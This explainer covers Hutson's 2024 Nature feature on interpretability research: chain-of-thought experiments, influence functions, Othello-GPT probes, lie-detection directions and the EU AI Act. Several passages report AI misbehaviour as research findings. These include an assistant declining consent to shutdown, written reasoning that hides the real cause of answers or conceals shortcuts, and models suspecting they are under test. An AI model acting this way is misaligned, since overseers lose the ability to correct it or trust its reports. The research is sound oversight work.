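# Matthew Hutson's 2024 Nature feature on how researchers study the workings of large language models

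## The article and the problem it describes

*How does ChatGPT 'think'?* (2024) is a news feature by the science journalist Matthew Hutson about attempts to find out how large language models (LLMs) produce their answers. Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on LLMs, which are neural networks trained to predict the next piece of text. Nature published the feature online on 14 May 2024 and in print on 30 May, in volume 629, pages 986–988. The Nature Podcast released a spoken version of just under 18 minutes, *Audio long read* (2024), on 24 May. Scientific American reprinted the full text as *How Does ChatGPT Think?*

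Hutson argues that even the people who build LLMs do not know why the models answer as they do, that researchers have started to borrow methods from psychology and neuroscience to find out, and that somebody, probably the companies, has to take responsibility for this work. After setting out the problem, he describes some odd and humanlike behaviour by the models. He then covers researchers who question chatbots much as a psychologist questions a person, others who measure and alter a model's internal activity, and others who try to work out what single neurons do, before ending with regulation. Nearly all the scientists he quotes on these methods work on such methods themselves, so the doubts in the article mostly come from inside the field.

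### What is inside a neural network

A neural network is a long calculation. Its smallest unit, the neuron, takes in some numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the products and a constant, and passes the total through a simple function to give a single number:

output = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b)

Here the x's are the inputs, the w's are the weights and b is the constant. One common choice of f turns negative totals into zero and leaves positive totals unchanged. With inputs of 2 and 1, weights of 0.5 and −3 and a constant of 1, the total is −1 and the neuron outputs 0. If the second input falls to 0, the total and the output are both 2.

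The weights and constants are the network's parameters. Training adjusts them, and they then stay fixed while people use the model. The neuron's output is its activation, which changes with the input.

Neurons are arranged in layers, and each layer works on the previous one's output. An LLM first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. In every layer, a step called attention brings in information from earlier tokens, and a block of neurons then transforms the result. Engineers call this design a transformer. After the last layer, the model assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the calculation again.

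In training, a model predicts the hidden continuation of real text. After "The capital of France is", an untrained model gives "Paris" almost no chance, while a half-trained one might give it a probability of 0.2. The penalty is the negative logarithm of that probability, here about 1.6. An algorithm works out whether a small increase in each parameter would raise or lower the penalty, then shifts the parameter in the direction that lowers it. Once the probability of "Paris" reaches 0.5, the penalty has fallen to about 0.7. Training repeats this process over an enormous quantity of text. Nobody programs in what a capital is or decides which parameters should deal with France.

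David Bau, a computer scientist at Northeastern University who spent 20 years as a software engineer, told Hutson that if a website drops in Google's search results, someone at Google will have a good idea why. For LLMs, he said, "there is no such understanding". Programmers write conventional code for reasons, name its variables and record their changes, so an engineer can usually trace a strange result to a decision someone made. Bau's example is imperfect because search engines have themselves used machine learning for years, but the contrast holds for most conventional software.

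Size adds to the problem, since LLMs can have hundreds of billions of parameters. Reading 200 billion of them at one per second would take over 6,000 years. But a small network can be baffling too, because its parameters carry no labels, one neuron may take part in several unrelated tasks, and one fact may depend on many neurons. A full list of activations records exactly how the network arrived at an answer, but it is about as useful for understanding that answer as a list of the state of every transistor in a laptop would be for understanding why a spreadsheet shows a loss.

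Researchers call such systems black boxes, which is slightly misleading, because scientists who have a model's parameters can see everything inside it but lack a way to interpret it. Bau points out that they can look at every neuron and run the network millions of times, which no neuroscientist can do with a brain.

### The older tools of explainable AI

Explainable AI (XAI), the field that tries to make automated decisions understandable, is older than chatbots. Hutson starts with two of its standard methods.

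One technique highlights the parts of an image that led a program to label it "cat". The software can cover the picture one patch at a time and record how far the score for "cat" drops, or it can calculate how much a slight change to each pixel would affect the score. If the highlighted region is the sofa rather than the animal's ears, the program has probably learned to associate cats with sofas because cats in its training photographs sat on them.

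The other method approximates the opaque system with a simpler model. Researchers give the system a large number of cases, record its recommendations, and fit a decision tree to the results. The tree is a short series of yes-or-no questions that usually leads to the same recommendation. For a system that advises on parole, it might ask about age and then about earlier convictions. Anyone can follow the tree, but it might match the system in only 95 cases out of 100, and even when the two agree, the system may have reached its recommendation in a different way.

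Hutson attributes the difficulty with LLMs partly to their size, but the kind of work they do seems at least as important. An image classifier picks one label from a fixed set, whereas a chatbot's answer can run to hundreds of tokens, each of which would need its own highlighting. A decision tree needs a fixed list of facts about every case, which a free-form question doesn't provide. Highlighting can also show that "capital" and "France" mattered to the answer "Paris", but not the steps in between, which people want to know. The methods in the rest of the article are mostly attempts to find those steps. Mor Geva, a computer scientist at Tel Aviv University, told Hutson that XAI has grown rapidly since LLMs emerged.

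### Is there any reasoning to explain?

Some researchers doubt there is much to find in LLMs and describe them as "stochastic parrots", a phrase the linguist Emily Bender and colleagues coined in 2021. In this view, a model strings together patterns from its training text according to their probabilities, without understanding what the words mean. In-Mind's *Does ChatGPT think like humans?* similarly argues that thinking has to be about something, and that an LLM's "thoughts" are not grounded in the things its words refer to.

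Other researchers see reasoning, or at least something more than recombination. Hutson gives two pieces of evidence for this view. Kenneth Li of Harvard and colleagues trained a small model on only written lists of moves from the board game Othello and found a map of the board in its activations. A team at Anthropic, the company behind the chatbot Claude, traced a model's answers back to training texts and described its behaviour as role-playing, which the team placed somewhere between parroting and planning. Researchers who don't specialise in LLMs were also unsure. Tomaso Poggio, who has studied human intelligence and machine learning for more than 40 years, said in the McGovern Institute's *Smart bots* (2023) that a machine indistinguishable from a human was probably a long way off, but that for the first time in his life he saw a small chance of one within a year.

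The dispute mixes a question that experiments can answer with one that they probably can't. Researchers can examine a model's activations to find out whether it holds an internal map of an Othello board. If it does, "it only repeats sequences of text" is a poor description of the model. Whether having the map amounts to understanding Othello depends on what one means by understanding. Someone who insists that understanding requires grounding can accept Li's result in full and reply that the model has never seen a board. The research Hutson describes addresses the first question, and it is useful whatever a reader thinks about the second.

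### Who wants explanations, and for what

People already use LLMs to get medical advice, write code and summarise the news, although the models can produce misinformation, repeat social stereotypes and leak private information. They can also behave strangely. In 2023 the chatbot in Microsoft's Bing search engine declared its love for the technology columnist Kevin Roose and seemed to try to break up his marriage.

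According to Hutson, researchers want explanations to help them build safer, more efficient and more accurate systems, users want to know when to trust an answer, and regulators want to know what safeguards to require. These demands differ. A diagram of the neurons behind a wrong diagnosis might let an engineer repair the model, but it would be useless to a patient deciding whether to believe the diagnosis. Regulators are often concerned with fairness. The European Commission's *AI Act*, its public introduction to the EU's law on AI, gives the example of a job applicant. If nobody can find out why a system rejected her, it is hard to tell whether it treated her unfairly.

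Martin Wattenberg, a computer scientist at Harvard, has a more distant hope that understanding LLMs could help people understand how their own minds work. Bau says neuroscientists have taken an interest in his work for this reason. The hope is reasonable, but artificial neurons are only loosely modelled on biological ones. A mechanism that researchers find in a network shows one way of doing a task, and they would still have to check whether brains do it that way.

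### What the EU AI Act requires

Hutson describes a developing consensus that companies should at least try to explain their models and that regulations should enforce this. He cites no survey for this and relies mainly on Bau. He gives the example of the EU's AI Act, which he says requires explainability for "high-risk" systems, such as those used for remote biometric identification, law enforcement, or access to education, jobs and public services. Sandra Wachter, who studies technology regulation at the Oxford Internet Institute, told him that LLMs are not classed as high-risk and might escape the requirement except in some specific uses.

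The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, after the feature appeared. It requires less explanation than Hutson's summary suggests. Providers (the companies that develop high-risk systems) could probably meet its transparency requirements without knowing what any neuron does. The European Commission's *Article 13*, the official text as amended in July 2026, requires them to make their systems transparent enough for deployers (the organisations that use them) to interpret the output and use it appropriately. The instructions for use must cover matters such as accuracy, known risks and human oversight. They must also describe, but only "where applicable", the system's capacity to provide information that helps explain its output.

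The European Commission's *Article 86* gives people a right to an explanation of some decisions that affect them. It covers decisions that a deployer bases on output from most of the high-risk systems in Annex III, the Act's list of sensitive uses such as hiring, education and policing. If a decision has legal or similarly significant effects on someone who considers that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights, that person can demand a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Such an explanation falls far short of describing how the network itself works. A contribution published by AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, argues that even this right may have limited practical effect, because its scope is narrow and the EU's data-protection law, the GDPR, already contains an equivalent.

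Wachter's point is largely right because the Act classifies systems by their intended use, not their technology. The same LLM is high-risk when used to rank job applicants but not when used to write birthday poems. Whether general chatbots avoid that classification is less certain than it seemed in 2024. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) would treat a general-purpose system as high-risk if its provider presents it as good for almost anything and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses. An exclusion in the terms of service would not be enough if the marketing contradicted it. A company that turns a general chatbot into a hiring tool can also become subject to the provider's duties. The draft guidelines are not binding, but if the passage on general-purpose systems survives, Wachter's exception could cover many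 LLMs.

Hutson leaves out the chapter on general-purpose AI models, the part of the Act that deals most directly with LLMs. The chapter's rules have applied since 2 August 2025, and providers of models already on the market by then have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. Providers must document how they trained and tested a model, inform the businesses that build on it, and publish a summary of the training content. Providers of the most capable models must also assess and reduce serious risks. None of these duties requires providers to explain why a model gave a particular answer.

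The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that came into force on 27 July 2026, postponed the duties for high-risk systems. According to the Future of Life Institute's copy of the official text, *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), Article 13 will apply to the uses in Annex III from 2 December 2027 instead of August 2026. It will apply to AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, from 2 August 2028 instead of August 2027. Systems already on the market by then will mostly stay exempt unless their design changes significantly. One reason for the delay is that the technical standards are late. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, lists two missed deadlines and only one finished standard for high-risk systems, on quality management.

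The Omnibus did not postpone Article 86, so the right to an explanation has formally applied since 2 August 2026. But the rules that determine which systems are high-risk do not apply until December 2027 at the earliest, and it is unclear how anyone could use the right before then.

### Secrecy and responsibility

Bau does not think a gap in the law excuses the companies. He objects to how secretive firms such as OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, are about their largest models. OpenAI cites safety, and Hutson supposes that the company wants to stop bad actors from exploiting details of how the models work. Anyone with an account can question a chatbot, but researchers need the model's parameters to measure or change its activations. Outsiders therefore do most of that work on models whose parameters are public, which may differ from the models most people use.

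The companies do some of the research themselves. In 2023 OpenAI used its model GPT-4 to write explanations of individual neurons in the much older GPT-2, and several of the studies in Hutson's article come from Anthropic. Bau asks for more, saying "Somebody needs to be responsible for either doing the science or enabling the science". The safety argument is a fair reason not to release a model's parameters to everyone, but it seems a weaker reason to refuse outside scientists supervised access. Such access would provide much of the "enabling" he asks for.

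European law has since moved slightly towards his position. Under the Digital Omnibus, the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose AI, can order companies within its remit to give it access to their AI systems and explain them. It can also inspect their premises, question their staff, appoint independent experts to help, and fine companies that supply misleading information. Its remit includes systems whose provider also developed the underlying model, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT. These powers are for checking that companies obey the AI Act, and they do not give a university laboratory the right to study a model for its own purposes.

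## Questioning a model and tracing its answers to training text

Researchers who cannot see a model's parameters can still ask it questions, and Thilo Hagendorff, a computer scientist at the University of Stuttgart, wants to turn this into a discipline. His paper *Machine Psychology* (2023) proposes treating LLMs as participants in experiments that psychologists designed for people. "Psychology is well equipped to investigate black boxes," he told Hutson. Psychologists have spent decades drawing conclusions about minds they cannot observe directly by comparing what goes in with what comes out.

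Hutson introduces this work as asking models to explain themselves, but that is only a small part of it. In most of the experiments, a researcher varies a task, counts the answers and infers what the model can do, without relying on what the model writes about itself. The preprint also allows for questionnaires in which the model describes itself, but later tests have cast doubt on this method.

Hagendorff also defends using psychological vocabulary. Words like "intuition" help people explain each other's behaviour even though they match no particular set of brain cells. He thinks such words are useful for describing LLMs too, up to a point. He told Hutson it is nonsensical to say that an LLM has feelings or intentions, but not to say that it can learn or deceive. Deceiving normally requires an intention, so he presumably means something weaker, such as producing statements that mislead people.

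### An experiment on intuitive errors

*Human-like intuitive behavior and reasoning biases emerged in large language models* (Hagendorff, Fabi and Kosinski, 2023) compares how 455 people and ten OpenAI models, from GPT-1 to the GPT-4 version of ChatGPT, answered the same puzzles. The researchers based 150 of the puzzles on the cognitive reflection test, a set of short maths questions that each have a tempting wrong answer. In one puzzle, a colony of bats doubles every day and fills a cave in 60 days, and the question is when the cave was half full. The tempting answer is 30 days, but the right one is 59. The researchers wrote new puzzles because the famous ones and their solutions were probably in the models' training text.

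| | Correct | Tempting wrong answer | Other answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 38% | 55% | 7% |
| GPT-3 (davinci-003) | 5% | 80% | 15% |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 59% | 15% | 26% |
| ChatGPT-4 | 96% | 0% | 4% |

The smallest models mostly gave confused answers (GPT-1 answered the bat question with "a lot"). Larger models gave the tempting answer instead, but ChatGPT largely avoided it. The pattern was similar for another 50 questions, which needed no maths but hid a false assumption, as in the old question about how many animals Moses took on the Ark, when it was Noah who took them. GPT-3 missed the error 72% of the time, while ChatGPT-4 answered 88% of the questions correctly.

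ChatGPT usually wrote out its working, so the researchers told it to give only a short answer. ChatGPT-4's score on the maths puzzles fell from 95% to 88%, and ChatGPT-3.5's did not change significantly, so written working explains only part of the improvement. Hagendorff and colleagues suggest that the newer models had developed something like a trained intuition from earlier exposure to similar tasks. New wording stops a model from reciting a stored answer, but the model may still have practised on the same type of puzzle, and very little practice may be enough. In puzzles of the bat type, the answer is always the total time minus one, and GPT-3's score on them rose from 12% to 92% when the researchers put seven solved examples in the prompt.

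The results also went out of date quickly. A psychologist who had tested only GPT-3 could have concluded that LLMs share a human weakness, and would have been wrong within months. Even among older models, according to *(Ir)rationality and cognitive biases in large language models* (2024), most wrong answers were not the errors that people typically make on the same tasks. GPT-3.5 made the human error most often, but in only 21.7% of its responses.

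### Wording, memory and suspicion

Hagendorff, Bau and Sam Bowman, a computer scientist at New York University and Anthropic, told Hutson that LLMs are more suggestible than people, and that rephrasing a question can change their behaviour drastically. The language of the question also matters. *Cross-linguistic patterns of cognitive biases in large language models* reports tests in which ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini did identical tasks in English, Hebrew and Russian. On a logic puzzle that reveals a preference for confirming evidence, only ChatGPT in Russian showed the bias. The models beat the human control group in every other combination of model and language.

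In an expanded version of the machine psychology preprint, Hagendorff and several colleagues advise researchers to test many variants of each task and shuffle the answer options. They also criticise earlier studies for copying tasks word for word from psychology papers, since those tasks may have been in a model's training data. *The Personality Illusion* (2025) adds that many human tests rely on cultural context and lived experience that a model doesn't have.

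A newer problem, which shuffling the options does not solve, is that some models suspect they are being tested. In November 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5.2 voiced this suspicion more often than other recent Claude models. The company said this made the model's behaviour in real use harder to predict, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported that a pre-release version considered in 96% of cases that it might be in a test of its alignment. People also behave differently when they think someone is watching, but experimenters can disguise a study's purpose from human volunteers. This is getting harder to do with models trained on text about such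 studies.

### Do the questionnaires measure anything?

A psychological test is useful if its score predicts what someone does outside the test. In *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025) examined whether standard tests of sexism, racism and moral values do this for 17 models. They compared each model's sexism score with the language it used in reference letters for men and women, its racism score with the neighbourhoods it recommended to users who differed only in race, and its moral values scores with the advice it gave on everyday dilemmas.

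Small rewordings mostly didn't change the answers, but reversing the order of the options often did. When the options were reversed, Qwen 2.5 7B, a small open model, kept only 19% of its answers on the sexism test. Models with better scores for sexism and racism tended to behave worse, even though the two scores rose and fell together across models, as they do in people. Gemini 2.5 Flash, for example, scored low on sexism but wrote letters praising women for their warmth and generosity. Jung and colleagues suspect that a blunt question about women triggers a model's safety training, whereas a request for a letter does not.

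Perhaps these tests cover the wrong things. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras (2026) wrote 300 questions about habits that LLMs do have, such as refusing too readily or adding unrequested disclaimers. Each of 25 models answered every question 30 times. Contreras then collected 2,500 ordinary responses from the same models, and 151 people rated a sample of them for the same habits.

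The models' self-descriptions were very consistent but almost useless. Their average correlation with the human ratings was 0.09, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. The human ratings correlated at 0.51 with those of three LLM judges, so the raters were not the main problem. Claude Opus 4.6 described itself as far less guarded than average, but people rated it slightly more guarded than average. Wordiness was the only trait with some agreement, at 0.40. These figures are rough because they cover only 25 models, but a strong average relationship would have shown up. A better way to learn how cautious a model is would be to give it a risky task and watch what it does, which is closer to what Hagendorff originally had in mind.

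### Chain-of-thought prompting

Asking a model how it reached a particular answer is more modest than asking what it is like. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) got models to write out their steps by putting a few sample questions with worked solutions before the real question. The models continued in the same style.

Hutson reproduces their best-known example, in which a cafeteria has 23 apples, uses 20 for lunch and buys 6 more. The model answered 27 when the sample question came with only its final answer, but when the sample showed the working, the model wrote that 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9, the right answer.

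PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters, solved 17.9% of a set of school maths problems without the worked steps and 56.9% with them. Small models wrote fluent but illogical steps, and their scores stayed the same or fell. The 8-billion-parameter version of PaLM, for example, dropped from 4.9% to 4.1%.

An LLM uses its own earlier output to generate each new token, so a written "3" can serve as an input to the next step. Wei and colleagues tested other explanations on LaMDA, another Google model, which solved 6.5% of the maths problems without steps and 14.3% with them. They found that the steps helped only when they had content and came before the answer. To test whether the longer output merely gave the model more time to calculate, they had it write a row of dots before the answer, and it scored 6.4%. To test whether the steps only reminded it of relevant facts, they had it give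 the answer first and the steps afterwards, and it scored 6.1%.

These results show that a model can use its written steps, but not that the steps contain everything that affected the answer. Hutson presents the technique as a way to get LLMs to show their "thinking", but Wei and colleagues wanted better answers and wrote that "interpretability is just a side effect".

### When the written reasoning leaves out the cause

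In 2023 Miles Turpin, Bowman and colleagues tested whether the steps a model writes out give the real reason for its answer. *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* describes prompts in which the correct option in every sample question was A. The model then got a new question whose answer might be B. If it switched to A, the researchers knew the pattern was the cause, because they had changed nothing else. They could then look for any mention of the pattern in the written reasoning.

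Scientific American's reprint of Hutson's article includes one of the results, in which a model judged whether it is plausible that Wayne Rooney "shot from outside the 18". When the preceding answers were not all A, the model wrote that Rooney is a soccer player and shooting from outside the 18-yard box is part of soccer, so the sentence is plausible. After a run of A's, it wrote that the phrase is uncommon in soccer and probably refers to American football or golf, and it chose A, "implausible". The models usually followed the pattern and almost never mentioned it. Turpin and colleagues also tried other biases, such as having a user suggest an answer. Across 13 reasoning tasks, the biases they tried lowered accuracy by as much as 36%.

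Hutson compares this to a recruiter who favours people like himself and sincerely says he hired the best candidate. Sandra Wachter, who studies technology regulation at Oxford, told him that chain of thought "can still be useful" if users distrust it in the healthy way they would a person. That seems right for a maths problem, where a reader can check each step. It is less reassuring for a job application, where the reader wants to know whether something improper affected the decision and the text may leave that out.

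Companies have since trained models to reason at length before they answer, but this has not solved the problem. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Anthropic researchers added hints to questions. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time.

Researchers dispute how much such tests prove. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, ran hint tests on three small open models and got the familiar result. When a model switched to the hinted option, its reasoning did not mention the hint at least 80% of the time. But they object to calling all this reasoning unfaithful. They argue that any short text has to leave out most of what happens in a network, so the reasoning may be incomplete without being false.

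The researchers offer two main pieces of evidence. First, they replaced the written reasoning with three dots and checked whether the answer changed. In many set-ups, it changed in more than 20% of the cases where the reasoning had omitted the hint, which means that the text had affected the answer. Second, they generated many responses to each question. When the hint was a Stanford professor's supposed opinion, the chance that at least one of 16 responses mentioned it was close to 90% for one model but below 50% for the other two. When they hid the hint in formatting or metadata, generating more responses made little difference.

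Zaman and Srivastava are right that omission alone doesn't make the written steps a sham, but the Rooney answer shows why this is limited comfort. The false remark about golf may well have led the model to answer "implausible", but the written steps still didn't reveal why the model made that remark. Users also normally read only one response, rather than 16.

Penalising what a model writes in its reasoning can make that reasoning a less complete record of what the model does. In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026), Google described a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to a model's written reasoning. Open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Google gave this as an example of why it does not penalise written reasoning.

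### How influence functions work

Researchers can look for the training texts behind an answer instead of relying on the model's own account. Influence functions, a technique from statistics, estimate how the answer would change if researchers removed one text and trained the model again. The estimate requires no retraining, which would take too much computation to repeat for millions of texts. The Anthropic study that Hutson describes, *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues, 2023), scaled the technique to models with up to 52 billion parameters.

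The calculation starts from the loss, the penalty that falls as a text becomes more probable to the model. The gradient of the loss lists how much a slight increase in each parameter would change it. The estimate combines two gradients:

influence = (gradient of the answer's loss)ᵀ × H⁻¹ × (gradient of the training text's loss)

The rightmost gradient shows which way an extra copy of the training text would push each parameter. The Hessian, H, is a table that describes how the total training loss curves as the parameters move. Where the loss curves steeply, a large movement would raise the loss on the rest of the training data, so multiplying by the inverse, H⁻¹, shrinks the movement. Multiplying this movement by the first gradient entry by entry and adding up the products, as the ᵀ indicates, gives the change in the answer's probability. A positive result means that more of this text would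 make the answer more likely.

Suppose a model has a single parameter, the answer's gradient is −2, the text's gradient is −3 and H is 4. The influence is then −2 × ¼ × −3 = 1.5. Both losses fall when the parameter rises, so training on the text makes the answer more likely. If the text's gradient were +3, the influence would be −1.5, and training on the text would make the answer less likely.

For 52 billion parameters, H would have more than 10²¹ entries, so Grosse and colleagues used a much smaller approximation that treats each layer separately. They also left out the attention parameters and searched only a fraction of the training text. Earlier researchers had found that influence scores poorly predict the effect of actually retraining a neural network. Grosse and colleagues accept this and interpret the score more narrowly, as the effect of slightly adjusting the finished model to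 fit the extra text while keeping its other outputs much the same.

### The shutdown example

In Hutson's example, a user tells an AI assistant that the experiment is over and asks whether it consents to being shut down. The assistant replies that it does not, because it enjoys living and learning and would like to continue. Grosse and colleagues then looked for the training passages that most influenced this reply.

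In a model with 810 million parameters, the 20 top-ranked passages shared short strings of words with the conversation but had little or nothing to do with its meaning. One was about bishops in the American colonies, where churches had "grown accustomed to existing" under their own authority. Another was about an Israeli government that had no right "to continue existing". In the 52-billion-parameter model, the top passages shared few words with the conversation but had a similar theme. The first came from Arthur C. Clarke's novel *2010: Odyssey Two*, in which the computer Hal asks a human crew why they have to leave. In the second, a man dying of thirst in a desert meets a snake.

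Hutson writes that the model drew on these sources to compose its response, but Grosse and colleagues calculated the influences on smaller models. The reply came from a larger assistant that, unlike the smaller models, had been further trained on human preferences. The researchers acknowledge this difference and say they are not sure how far their findings apply to the assistant. The scores indicate which texts help make a pretrained model able to give such a reply, but not why the assistant gave it instead of politely agreeing.

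Influence on an answer was usually spread thinly over a great many training texts, which is evidence against the idea that the models mostly recite (one version of the "stochastic parrots" view). But a text had a noticeable influence only if the words related to the question came before the words related to the answer. For the prompt "The first President of the United States was", a sentence that names George Washington first and his office second would have almost no influence.

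### Do the top-ranked texts really matter?

People are good at finding themes after the fact, so a passage about Hal can look like a convincing source for a plea against shutdown even if it had little influence. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) tested the method on a case where they knew what it should find. They removed every sentence with a certain property from a body of text, then trained one model on the full text and another on the rest. If only the first model learned the property, the removed sentences had presumably taught it. They then ranked millions of training sentences by influence and counted how many of the top ten had the property.

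The best result was for a grammatical pattern that allows "there are few cars" but not "there are all cars", which appeared in up to 86% of the ten top-ranked sentences. For two other patterns the figure reached 51%, and for words like "himself" only 30%. For facts, such as Warsaw being the capital of Poland, at most 35% of the top-ranked sentences mentioned both things the fact connects. In a model trained on Wikipedia, two thirds of the top-ranked sentences mentioned only one. An ordinary keyword search found the "himself" sentences perfectly, but it did worse than the best influence method on facts and two of the grammatical patterns.

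Many of the misses in grammar may not have been mistakes, since a sentence like "The boy hurt his knee" can help a model learn "the boy hurt himself". Facts were also hard to isolate, because removing the relevant sentences often left the model's accuracy nearly unchanged. The models were small, of the GPT-2 type, and trained on at most 5.6 billion tokens. The method might do better on larger models if they respond more to meaning, as the shutdown example suggests. Still, these figures should worry anyone who wants to use influence scores to decide which author to pay or which document to blame for a false claim.

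In *Concept Influence*, Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026) think part of the trouble comes from starting with one particular answer, because the search then favours texts that happen to share its wording. They instead measure a text's influence on a concept inside the model, such as malice, using a pattern of activations that stands for it. They tested this on models that had become more malicious after further training on data such as bad medical advice. Removing the top-ranked examples and training again reduced the malice, and on all four datasets their version did better than ordinary influence functions with about the same amount of computation. But the researcher has to decide in advance which concept to look for.

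## Reading and changing a model's internal activity

Kowal and colleagues used a pattern of activations to stand for malice, which is an example of another family of methods that Hutson compares to brain scans. Researchers record a model's activations, look for a pattern that goes with something they care about, and then alter the pattern to see whether the output changes. Neuroscientists have far less freedom with a brain, as Bau pointed out, and they also need the person's consent. Probably the biggest advantage of studying a model is that a researcher can run the same sentence twice with every number identical except one, so any change in the answer must come from that number.

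### The board inside Othello-GPT

In Othello, two players take turns placing black or white discs on an 8 × 8 board. A new disc flips any line of opposing discs that it traps between itself and another disc of its own colour. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small model, Othello-GPT, only on lists of moves. Each move was one of 60 tokens, one for each square except the four that hold discs from the start. They did not tell the model that the squares form a grid or that discs change colour.

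The researchers trained one version of the model on four-fifths of about 140,000 championship games and kept the rest for testing. They trained another on 20 million games of random legal moves. Hutson says the model learned from past games, but the version trained on random games chose far fewer illegal moves, at 0.01%, compared with 5.17% for the championship version and 93.29% for an untrained network. The researchers checked whether the moves were legal but didn't assess how good they were.

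Memorisation can't explain this. Li and colleagues trained another model on 20 million games, none of which began with C5, one of the four possible opening moves. That removed a quarter of all possible games, but the model's error rate was still only 0.02%.

To test whether the activations encoded the state of the board, the researchers trained probes, small classifiers that took the 512 activations after a given layer and predicted whether a square was black, white or empty. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results. At its best layer it misclassified 20.4% of squares, not much better than the 26.7% on an untrained network. A nonlinear probe, which has its own layer of neurons, had an error rate as low as 1.7%, but stayed above 25% on an untrained network.

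A probe can pick up information that the model never uses, so Li and colleagues also intervened. They adjusted the activations in small steps until the probe's output for one chosen disc changed to the opposite colour. They repeated this in every later layer, because those layers also draw on activations from earlier moves, which still reflect the old board. Then they compared the model's predictions with the moves legal on the altered board. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) report in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* that the predictions contained an average of 2.72 errors without the intervention and 0.12 with it.

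Nanda and colleagues found out why the linear probe had done so badly. Othello-GPT predicts moves for both sides, and it represents each disc as belonging to the player whose turn it is ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"). The pattern for "mine" means black on one move and white on the next, so a weighted sum cannot convert it into a colour. When they trained a linear probe on "mine", "yours" and "empty" instead, its accuracy rose from about 75% to 99.6%. They could also flip a disc more simply, by adding the "mine" direction to the activations, which left an average of 0.10 errors.

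Wattenberg told Hutson that having a model of the world is often easier than not having one. This is true for most of an Othello game, but in the second half Othello-GPT often arrived at the legal moves before the layer where the full board became readable. It may use shortcuts when few squares are empty. Flipping discs in these late positions still changed the predictions correctly, with 0.11 errors on average, so the model seems to use the board even if it also uses shortcuts.

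### What a probe's score is worth

An accuracy of 75% sounds like evidence of a fairly good map. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, shows that for the black and white discs it is no evidence at all. Garg compares each probe with a floor, which is the score that a classifier can reach from simple facts about the input without looking inside the model, and a ceiling, which is the best score that the full input allows:

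share of the gap recovered = (score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

For Othello, the floor comes from a classifier that gets a record of who placed each disc and when, but never works out any flips. It is right on 80% of squares, because many discs keep their original colour. The ceiling is 1, since the moves fully determine the board. In Garg's tests the linear probe for black and white scored 0.74:

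(0.74 − 0.80) / (1 − 0.80) = −0.30

The negative result means that the probe did worse than a method that ignores the game's central rule. For "mine" and "theirs", the linear probe scored 0.99 and the floor was 0.81. The probe therefore achieved about 95% of the possible improvement over the floor (0.18 / 0.19), or 92% using Garg's unrounded scores. This is good evidence that the activations contain information about flips.

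The same check weakens some claims about real LLMs. Chen and colleagues trained probes to read a user's age, gender, education and social class from the activations of Llama-2-Chat, with accuracies of 0.94 to 0.98. A classifier that only counted words and letter sequences in the conversations reached 0.92 to 0.98. The conversations were role-played and written to reveal these traits, so the probes' scores are weak evidence that the model forms a representation of its user.

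The evidence that models represent truth was stronger. Marks and Tegmark trained probes on true and false comparisons of numbers, then tested them on statements about Spanish translations. The probes reached an accuracy of 0.97, while a text-only classifier trained the same way scored 0.49, which is about chance.

### Zou's honesty direction

Andy Zou, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, wanted to know whether a model is being honest, which differs from whether its statements are true, because a model that repeats a common myth can be wrong without lying. In *Representation Engineering* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2023), a model processes each of a set of true statements twice, once after an instruction to be honest and once after an instruction to be dishonest. The researchers then subtract one set of activations from the other. Because the statement is the same in both runs,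 its topic and wording largely cancel out.

Principal component analysis, a standard statistical technique, finds the direction along which these differences vary most. Zou and colleagues first reverse the sign of every other difference, because the analysis normally subtracts the average, which would otherwise remove what the pairs have in common. If a model had two neurons and the differences were about (2, 0.1) and (1.9, −0.1), the direction would be close to (1, 0). To score a new text, the researchers multiply its activations by the direction, entry by entry, and add up the products, so activations of (1.5, 4) would score about 1.5.

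Hutson reports that the method could estimate whether a model was being truthful "with more than 90 percent accuracy in a simple lie-detection task". But the task only required using the direction to identify which instruction the model had received, in new examples of the same kind. Because the statements were true under both instructions, the method could succeed without detecting a lie.

Zou and colleagues also tried the detector on lies. In one scenario, the model plays a student who got a D- and has thrown away the teacher's gradebook. When the prompt added that the student had to avoid a bad grade, the model claimed a B+ and the detector's response grew stronger. But the detector also reacted to a remark that a higher grade might raise suspicion, which is reasoning about a lie rather than a lie. The researchers left a full evaluation to later work, and Zou told Hutson that he wanted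 better accuracy before anyone used such a system in real time.

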